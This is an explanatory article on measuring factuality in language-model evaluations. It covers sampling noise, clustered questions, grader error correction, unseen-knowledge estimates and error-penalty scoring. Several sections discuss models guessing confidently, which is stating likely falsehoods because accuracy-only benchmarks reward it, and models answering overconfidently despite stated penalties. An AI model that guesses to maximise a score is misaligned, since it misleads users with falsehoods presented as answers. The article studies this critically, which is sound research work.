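*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* applied paired comparisons to more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the variance of the paired difference is about p × (1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This is the same as the variance for one model alone. The rule lets readers roughly judge a published difference without seeing the individual answers. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% right, OpenAI's o3 51.6% and GPT-5 50.9%. If the rule holds there, the standard error of each difference is about 1.6 points, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is probably real, while the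 gap between o3 and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

We can also calculate how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about

n = 7.85 × variance of the paired difference / (difference)²

Miller concludes that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, when the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730 questions. But Miller also assumes no sampling noise. With one response per question and accuracies near 40%, the rule of thumb gives a variance of 0.24, which raises the number to about 2,100. A test of 1,000 questions can then reliably detect only differences of 4.3 points or more.

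### Ten wordings are not ten questions

The formulas above assume that the questions are independent. If a tester asks about 1,000 facts in ten wordings each, there are 10,000 answers, but a model that gets one wording of a fact right tends to get most of the others right too. The answers come in clusters, and each additional answer in a cluster adds less information than an answer about a new fact would.

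The intra-fact correlation measures how similar the results for one fact are. It is 0 if two wordings of a fact agree no more often than questions about different facts, and 1 if all wordings of a fact always succeed or fail together. The number of independent questions that would give the same precision is

effective number = facts × wordings / (1 + (wordings − 1) × correlation)

If a test asks about 1,000 facts in 10 wordings each, and answers about the same fact have a correlation of 0.6, the 10,000 answers are equivalent to 10,000/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1,560, independent ones. For a model with 40% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 points for 10,000 independent questions. Asking about each fact only once would give a standard error of 1.5 points, so the 9,000 extra answers reduce it by only 0.3 points. Even with unlimited wordings, the effective number of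 answers could not exceed 1,000/0.6, or about 1,670. A tester who wants a more precise overall score therefore needs more facts, though extra wordings are useful for showing how reliably the model answers.

The effect is large on real tests. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the clusters tripled the standard error.

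One remedy is to resample whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), whose test also uses paraphrases, draws questions at random and keeps all the paraphrases of each question together. It recalculates the result for many such draws, and the spread of these results measures the uncertainty.

In their WikiProfile test, Calderon and colleagues collected 80 responses per fact, or 172,000 from each model without thinking. They report shares of the 2,150 facts, not of the responses, which avoids overstating their precision. GPT-5 recalled 61.6% of the facts directly, with a standard error of about one percentage point. The true standard error is probably a little higher, since up to three facts can come from the same Wikipedia page.

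### Mistakes by the grader

A grader can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting scores with a formula from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

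true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model's measured accuracy is 40%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.95. The true accuracy is then 0.35/0.92, or about 38%. As a check, if 380 of 1,000 answers are right, the grader accepts about 369 of them and 31 of the 620 wrong answers. That makes 400 in all, which matches the measured 40%.

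The direction of the error depends on the model's true accuracy. With this grader, a model whose true accuracy is 10% would score 14.2%, because most of its answers are wrong and the grader accepts some of them. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 87.8%, because the grader also rejects some correct answers. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true accuracy of 62.5%.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the grader's error rates by grading some answers by hand. If the figures of 0.97 and 0.95 came from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the test had 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the true accuracy would be about 33% to 43%. The uncorrected interval, 37% to 43%, is narrower only because it doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. People also make mistakes when grading by hand. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes affect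 the estimates of the grader's error rates, and that a tester can correct for them if the human error rates are known.

Model graders seem to make few mistakes on short factual answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the SimpleQA grader on two. In the check by a third annotator, the grader rejected 15 of about 959 right answers, or 1.6%. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labeled 400 short answers. The grader agreed with each of them (a kappa of 0.97 and 0.93) about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.95). Calderon and colleagues compared a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with one based on GPT-5, and the two agreed on 98.2% of responses. This is weaker evidence, because two graders can make the same mistake.

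Graders make more mistakes when the form of the answer leaves room for judgment. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 judgments per grader. On general knowledge questions, Gemma-2-27B had a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 1%. On mathematics problems, its false positive rate was 15%, while GPT-4o had a false negative rate of 10%, and every mistake involved units of measurement. The choice of grader could change a score by many points.

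*Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes a legal test in which the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all of the disagreements, the grader rejected answers that were right but not specific enough. The model got 72% right by the human labels but only 62% by the grader's.

Graders can also have trouble telling an abstention from a wrong answer. For a Korean version of SimpleQA, *KoSimpleQA* (2025) reports that the grader agreed with experts on this distinction in only 75% of cases. The grader too often counted irrelevant or garbled responses as abstentions. New grading instructions raised agreement to 98%. Such mistakes don't affect accuracy, but they would distort any score that treats abstentions differently from errors. Haas and colleagues also rewrote their instructions, partly so that a model can't gain by listing several guesses. A response that never settles on one guess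 now counts as not attempted.

Testers comparing models can check the grader once and use the same correction for every model only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for each of them. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 38%, but the second writes longer answers, and the grader's specificity for these is 0.90 instead of 0.95. The second model's measured accuracy would be 43%, and a correction based on the first model would reduce it only to 41%, making the second model seem 3 points better than the first.

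Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.92 for the grader in our example and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored only 0.09 when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can reverse their ranking, and in one comparison the better model came out clearly worse. Fiedler advises testers to measure the grader's quality separately for each model before applying the same correction to them all. Graders of short factual answers are usually far better than this, so a reversal is much less likely, but small differences between models remain doubtful.

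The grader's instructions are another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* finds that standard errors can be 53–70% too small when they ignore the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt, which would make the true uncertainty two to three times as large as reported. These figures come from ratings of safety and political ideology, and the effect is probably smaller for factual answers.

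### Counting what nobody has seen

To estimate how many facts a model could state beyond those covered by a tester's questions, researchers have borrowed a method from ecology. An ecologist who has caught many butterflies can use the number of species caught only once to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. If that number is high, many other species have probably not been caught yet.

Suppose we ask a model 100 times to name a theorem, and it gives these answers:

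| Theorem | Times named |
|---|---|
| Pythagorean theorem | 40 |
| Fermat's last theorem | 25 |
| Gödel's incompleteness theorem | 15 |
| Central limit theorem | 12 |
| Two others | 2 each |
| Four others | 1 each |

The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next answer will be a new theorem is the number of theorems named exactly once divided by the number of answers. Here that is 4/100, or 4%. The reason is that any given answer, had it come last, would have been new only if no other answer named the same theorem, which is true of four of the 100 answers.

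The estimate needs a lot of data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses a similar count of facts seen once in training, quotes a bound on the estimate's error. With 95% probability, the error is at most 52 percentage points for 100 answers, which is too large to be useful, and at most 0.7 points for 600,000. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the method is most useful for rare items and does worse than simple frequencies for common ones.

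A probability of 4% still doesn't determine how many theorems are missing. It could belong to one theorem or be split among thousands of very rare ones. The basic estimate of the number of new theorems in the next 100 answers is the number named once, minus the number named twice, plus the number named three times, and so on. In the example, this is 4 − 2 = 2, because the terms for the four common theorems happen to cancel out.

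### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model for items of knowledge many times. For theorems, they sent the same prompt 30,000 times and requested 20 theorems each time.
2. Remove invalid answers. A theorem had to appear on Wikipedia or in one of two mathematical databases, and its name had to include the word "theorem".
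3. Merge different names for the same item, such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem".
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Estimate how many new items would appear if the questioning continued for 100 times as long.

The total is the number of items seen plus the estimated number unseen. These are the results for theorems:

| Model | Seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
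|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but 4o had the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. Li and colleagues consider this a success for the method, since 4o is the newer model and had more training data.

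The estimates were tested by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part would contain. The predictions were close even when the hidden part was three times as large as the rest. But the totals in the table assume 100 times as many further answers, and nobody has checked an extrapolation that long.

One reason to distrust KnowSum's estimate of unseen items is that small changes in the counts can change it a lot. To predict how many new items would appear in t times as many further answers, the basic formula multiplies the number of items seen once by t, the number seen twice by −t², the number seen three times by t³ and so on, then adds the results. With t = 100, these terms become enormous, so KnowSum uses a smoothed version that shrinks the multipliers and ignores items seen more than k times, where k is 6, 8 or 10. With k = 6, a theorem named once adds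 5.8 to the estimate, one named twice subtracts 14.3, and one named three times adds 19. Our ten theorems would give an estimate of about −5 unseen theorems. The counts are steadier with 600,000 answers, but the estimate can still be sensitive to them.

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates hardly grew beyond about t = 80. For any fixed k, the smoothed multipliers approach fixed limits as t grows (6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1 for k = 6), so the estimate would level off whatever the data looked like. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that the models were running out of theorems.

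### Knowledge or variety?

According to the table, LLaMA-3-3B, a model with three billion parameters, knows more theorems than ChatGPT-4o and more than six times as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is hard to believe. If ChatGPT-4o's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 counts in favor of the method because it matches expectations, these results should count against the method. A broader count, which also included lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items, gave nearly the same total for LLaMA-3-3B (2,640) as for the much larger LLaMA-3-70B (2,645).

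A more likely explanation is that some models keep naming the same famous theorems. A model that begins every list with Pythagoras and Fermat and continues much the same way each time may produce only 120 different theorems in 30,000 lists, even if it could state a thousand others when asked for them by name.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence for this themselves. They also use KnowSum to measure the variety of answers to open-ended prompts, such as asking a model to invent a job it might like. These prompts have no right answers, so the estimate can't reflect knowledge. LLaMA-3-3B again did very well, with an estimated 3,386 jobs, while DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had 10 each. The researchers attribute the low figures to more deterministic output, which could equally explain why both models have such low totals for theorems. The job and theorem estimates don't match perfectly,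 since ChatGPT-3.5 produced few jobs but many theorems.

The totals also depend on the settings. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, even though the model's parameters, and therefore its stored knowledge, stayed the same. Li and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest totals, which is reasonable when looking for as much knowledge as possible, but the best prompt for one model may not be the best for another.

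Clustering is a problem here too, because the formula treats the 600,000 answers as independent draws. They come from 30,000 lists, and a model that has just written "Pythagorean theorem" is unlikely to name it again in the same list. Naming a theorem also doesn't require knowing its content, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

KnowSum estimates how many correct items a model would eventually list under a particular prompt, which is useful to someone who asks for unfamiliar theorems and keeps getting the Pythagorean theorem. If a list of theorems exists, it is better to find out how many the model knows by asking about them directly. Li and colleagues had such a list, with 2,558 entries containing the word "theorem". A tester could pick 200 of these at random and ask the model to state each one. If it got 120 right, it would know about 1,530 of the theorems on the list, with a 95% interval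 of roughly 1,360 to 1,710. This would take 200 questions instead of 30,000.

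## Why does scoring by accuracy reward guessing?

If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and "I don't know" has none. A test that reports only accuracy therefore favors guessing, even though about 364 in 365 such guesses are false. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Nature* in April 2026 that this incentive helps explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. They also explain why a model can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true.

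### How true text leads to false statements

A model pretrained on enough sentences like "Anna Berg's birthday is March 4" learns to predict a date after "birthday is". If the pretraining text never mentions Peter Lund's birthday, no date is more likely than another, so a model that predicts well gives each of the 365 dates about the same probability. A date sampled from the model is then almost certain to be wrong. The model could avoid this error by never giving a date, but then it would predict its training text badly, because a date usually follows those words.

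To cover other kinds of error as well, Kalai and colleagues relate generating statements to a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this if we accept a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. The resulting classifier then faces a test in which half of the statements come from the training distribution, which contains only true ones, and the other half are false statements picked at random. They prove that

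share of false output ≥ 2 × share misclassified − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

For Peter Lund's birthday, one date is valid and 364 are false. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies the true statements, which make up half of the test. With δ at zero, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's answers must be false. Counting directly gives the same figure (364/365).

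The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability of those same statements in its training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, but it concerns how often a model generates statements, not how sure it is of an answer. A chatbot that abstained whenever it was unsure could have a large δ and still be well calibrated in the weather forecaster's sense.

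A good model can tell valid spellings from invalid ones and rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one.

### Facts seen exactly once

For facts without any pattern, one can estimate the minimum share of false answers by counting how many facts appear only once in the training text. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved the original version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2026 version also allows for prompts and abstentions:

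share of false output ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The share seen once is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 200 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The share seen once is 20%, and the two correction terms subtract about half a percentage point each. If δ is zero, at least 19% of the model's answers about birthdays will be false. With a million statements, the term for N grows to 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%.

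In the proof, the errors come from facts that never appeared in the training data, not from facts that appeared once. The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates how often the next question will be about something new, just as it did for theorem names in the Good–Turing method. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that memorizes every answer it has seen, even once, and picks at random when it has seen none. Its share of false answers is close to the lower bound, so no one can raise the bound by much.

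Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. When the same learner gets a question it has never seen answered, it abstains at the rate found in the text and guesses the rest of the time.

The proof assumes that all the training text is true, that each fact can be worded in only one way, and that the right answer to each question is drawn at random, independently of the others. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that this last assumption is unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails.

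Assuming that answers are random can make the minimum too high, because real facts often come with clues, such as Jean Marais's French name. The minimum is also useless for questions with few possible answers. For a true-or-false question, E is 1, so the correction of 2/E is 2, which exceeds any possible error rate.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the original proof's related assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model would then almost never state a truth it hasn't read. They instead assume that some unseen statements are more plausible than others, and conclude that discoveries and hallucinations come from the same pool of unseen statements. In their experiments, models trained on data with more facts that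 appear only once also produced more correct new answers about materials and DNA sequences. Removing rare facts from the training data might therefore reduce a model's discoveries along with its falsehoods.

The share of facts seen once doesn't explain every kind of hallucination either. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's references, yet chatbots have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. This fits the WikiProfile results, in which leading models failed to recall many facts they had encoded.

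The bound also applies only to models that still imitate their training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper, gives the example of a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never hallucinates. Its δ is large, but that isn't a defect in a product meant to answer questions.

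### Testing the bound on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025; final version in *PNAS*, February 2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how facts that appear only once in the training data affect hallucination. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films, listing an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied the share of facts seen only once from 0 to 100% by changing how often facts were repeated. As that share rose, the share of false output rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%.

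A result of 50% when every fact appears once doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns looked at the direction of these relationships but did not strictly check the inequality. The rise may also have another cause. With the number of statements fixed at 10,000, a lower share of once-seen facts presumably means fewer different facts, so a bigram model has fewer chances to attach the wrong year to a director.

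They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. This supports the theory in a setting built to resemble its assumptions, but it doesn't show how much of a modern chatbot's hallucination comes from rare facts.

Their most surprising result is that deliberately making a model less calibrated can reduce hallucination. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training, the smallest T5 model's rate of false statements fell by about 40%. On the GPT-2 models, which work more like today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%.

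Miao and Kearns report that the method did not harm accuracy, but their baseline is the model just before the repetition began. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly. They also warn that a model may produce the repeated facts more often when it generates text freely. A model that mostly produces repeated facts will make fewer false statements without any gain in factual knowledge.

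The paper lists A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech as its reviewers. These are presumably Kalai and Vempala, so the review included their own judgment of the test.

### When is it worth answering?

In the training that follows pretraining, developers use test scores to decide which changes to keep. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. If the test reports accuracy, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

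An error penalty of L changes the average score for answering to

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p × (1 + L) is greater than L, so a model should answer only when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Error penalty | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 1/3, a random guess among four options neither gains nor loses points on average. The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 instead of 3.

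Testers can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns these scores into 1, 0 and −3, so both systems rank models in the same order.

Examiners have long used such rules. Examples in the preprint include India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT. These exams state the penalty in the instructions, so students can decide when to guess.

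The rule works only if a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance for answers that are right only 60% of the time. With a penalty of 3, its estimate implies an average gain of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points per answer, but it actually loses an average of 0.6. An error penalty therefore tests both a model's factual knowledge and how accurately it estimates its chance of being right.

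Guessing is even more attractive when the grader mistakenly accepts some wrong answers. The grader in our earlier example accepted 5% of them, so without a penalty for errors, even a wrong answer earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

### Ten influential tests

To find out how common accuracy scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used by four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine mark each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice tests of knowledge), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields).

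The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score below a partly false answer.

The researchers chose these tests for their influence, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for all tests. The collection behind one of the leaderboards also includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. The problem also affects some of the nine tests more than others. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, and a model seldom has reason to abstain from such tasks. But on tests of knowledge such as GPQA, a model that abstains when it is unsure misses points that a guessing model can earn.

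### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show how accuracy can favor a model that makes many more errors. The last two columns are calculated from their results, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
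| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores 51.4 points lower. The ranking changes once the penalty exceeds 4.6/56, or about 0.08, so a small penalty is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. However, both models score below zero with a penalty of 1, so a model that abstained on every question would score higher than either.

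o4-mini's higher accuracy might suggest that it knows more. To test this, Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini then almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly but significantly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy on the ordinary test had come from abstaining, not from knowing less.

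The extra guesses were mostly wrong. GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so if its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. It had been right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, so it had generally declined the ones it was less likely to get right.

OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives different figures for the same comparison. The newer model got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, and o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The conclusion is the same, but the newer model abstained on 52% of questions in the announcement's figures and on 63% in the *Nature* test. Such a difference in abstention can change an accuracy score by several points, even if the model's knowledge is the same.

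### A check that lowers accuracy

In a larger experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a simple way to reduce errors. They had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then asked it whether the two answers were consistent. They kept the first answer if the two were consistent and replaced it with an abstention if they were not.

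The table shows average scores for four models, without and with this check. "Not stated" means the prompt contained only the question. "Stated" means it also explained how the answer would be scored.

| Model | No penalty, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
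| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut the share of wrong answers from 28% to 9% and the share of correct answers from 71% to 61%. It removed 19 wrong answers for every 10 right ones, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show only the drop in correct answers.

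With a penalty of 1, the check helps all four models, whether or not the prompt states the rule. The results from prompts that don't state it imply that any penalty above about 0.5 would be enough. Testers who only want to stop punishing this kind of check could therefore add a penalty without changing the questions.

Stating the rule also lets the model adjust to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt explained the scoring, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the rule makes comparisons fairer too, because the same model can be best under every penalty if it knows which one applies. When the penalty is secret, a cautious model will win if it is high and a bold model will win if it is low, and neither ranking shows which model is better.

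A model's accuracy can depend a lot on how readily it guesses. When told to make its best guess, Opus 4.5 got 46% right instead of 37%, without the check and with no new knowledge. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, since they were already answering nearly every question.

The gains in the third column come from a different check. Abstaining is pointless when there is no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two responses instead. For Gemini 3 Pro, the fall from 0.71 to 0.61 and the rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore come from different procedures. Picking the better response might also have raised accuracy if the prompt had not stated the rule. The result shows that a developer can benefit from a second response under any stated rule, but not that abstaining stops lowering accuracy once the rule is known.

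Kalai and colleagues also tried stated penalties of 3 and 9. Their chart of abstention rates shows that, with one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But they did not abstain enough. Without the check, all four had negative average scores at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

A negative score at penalty 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered, even though the scoring rule in the prompt made answering worthwhile only when its chance of being right was above 75%. At penalty 9, a negative score means it was right on fewer than 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but a model may instead have judged its chances correctly and failed to follow the rule.

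A positive score doesn't prove that a model is choosing well which questions to answer. Suppose it answers 100 questions with a 99% chance of being right on each and another 100 with a 60% chance. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it gains 96 points on the first group and loses 60 on the second, on average. Its total is 36 points, but it should have abstained on the second group.

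### Does the incentive explain what models do?

The experiment shows that accuracy can make a useful check look harmful, but not that any developer rejected such a check for that reason. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3, which used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had a lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Incentives other than leaderboards may also matter. For example, the training pair with a definition of malaria rated above "I don't know what malaria is" discourages abstention even without a leaderboard.

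Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. An explanation that blames the tests everyone uses is convenient for a company that also decides how to train its own models. But readers can check the algebra, and the researchers have published their code. The four-model experiment cost about $2,800, so another group could easily repeat it.

A more practical objection is that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model could follow every stated rule and still guess freely when someone just asks a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. Testers could score these questions too, with penalties suited to the subject. This would show whether a model can judge for itself that an error about an elevator's capacity is worse than one about an acronym. A stated rule can't test this because it already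 specifies how much an error matters.

Users may also dislike a chatbot that often declines to answer. Wei Xing, an assistant professor of mathematics, argues in a ScienceAlert article that users want confident answers and that working out how certain a model is takes more computation than guessing. On this view, new scoring rules would not change the business incentives that favor guessing. The two-answer check, for example, requires two responses and a comparison for every question. It also left Gemini 3 Pro abstaining on about 30% of SimpleQA, though the rate would presumably be lower on ordinary, easier questions.

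A chatbot could also say "I'm not sure, but possibly 1962", which many users would find more useful than either a bare guess or a refusal. But if 1962 is wrong, the grader will probably mark the response the same way as a wrong answer given without any doubt.

### Training with rewards for abstention

Developers can also build an error penalty into training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward responses more likely. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied r, the reward for abstaining.

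Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it earns more than abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2. The table gives this threshold and the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
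| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The models responded to the reward much as the formula predicts. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining can't raise the expected score at the first setting, and neither model abstained. Higher rewards made both models abstain more.

At the highest reward for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference from Qwen to the larger model being more robust, but the models' accuracy before training may be a simpler explanation. Granite got 46.8% right when it had to answer. If it couldn't tell which answers were right, it would earn 0.3 per question by always abstaining and lose 0.06 by always answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, so always answering would earn it 0.35, slightly more than always abstaining. A reward that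 suits one model can therefore lead a weaker one to abstain on every question.

After training, Qwen's share of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. When the untrained model was given an "I don't know" option, it got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong. Whether training improved on that depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, the untrained model with this option would score 38.1 points per 100 questions and the trained one 37.7, so training didn't raise the score. With a penalty of 3, the untrained model would score −16.5 and the trained one 17.1.

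The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of up to five points. The fall in wrong answers is too large to be chance, but smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Training was less successful at teaching abstention on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never abstained on these before training, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and Granite still never abstained afterwards. It did improve at the problems, getting 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues also tried teaching it to abstain before the reward training, by replacing a random 30% of the answers in a set of medical training examples with "I don't know". This version got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. It made fewer errors than the version that never abstained, but it was right on a smaller share of the questions it answered (57% against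 66%). It would score higher only with an error penalty of about 4 or more.

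## What do benchmarks that count abstentions show?

Testers can combine counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score in several ways, which can rank the same models differently. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy on one test that counts abstentions but came third on the test's main score.

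### Five measures from three counts

Let c, w and a be the shares of all questions that a model gets right, gets wrong and declines, so that c + w + a = 1. These are the usual measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | c |
| Accuracy given an attempt | c / (c + w) |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2c / (1 + c + w) |
| Net score | c − w |
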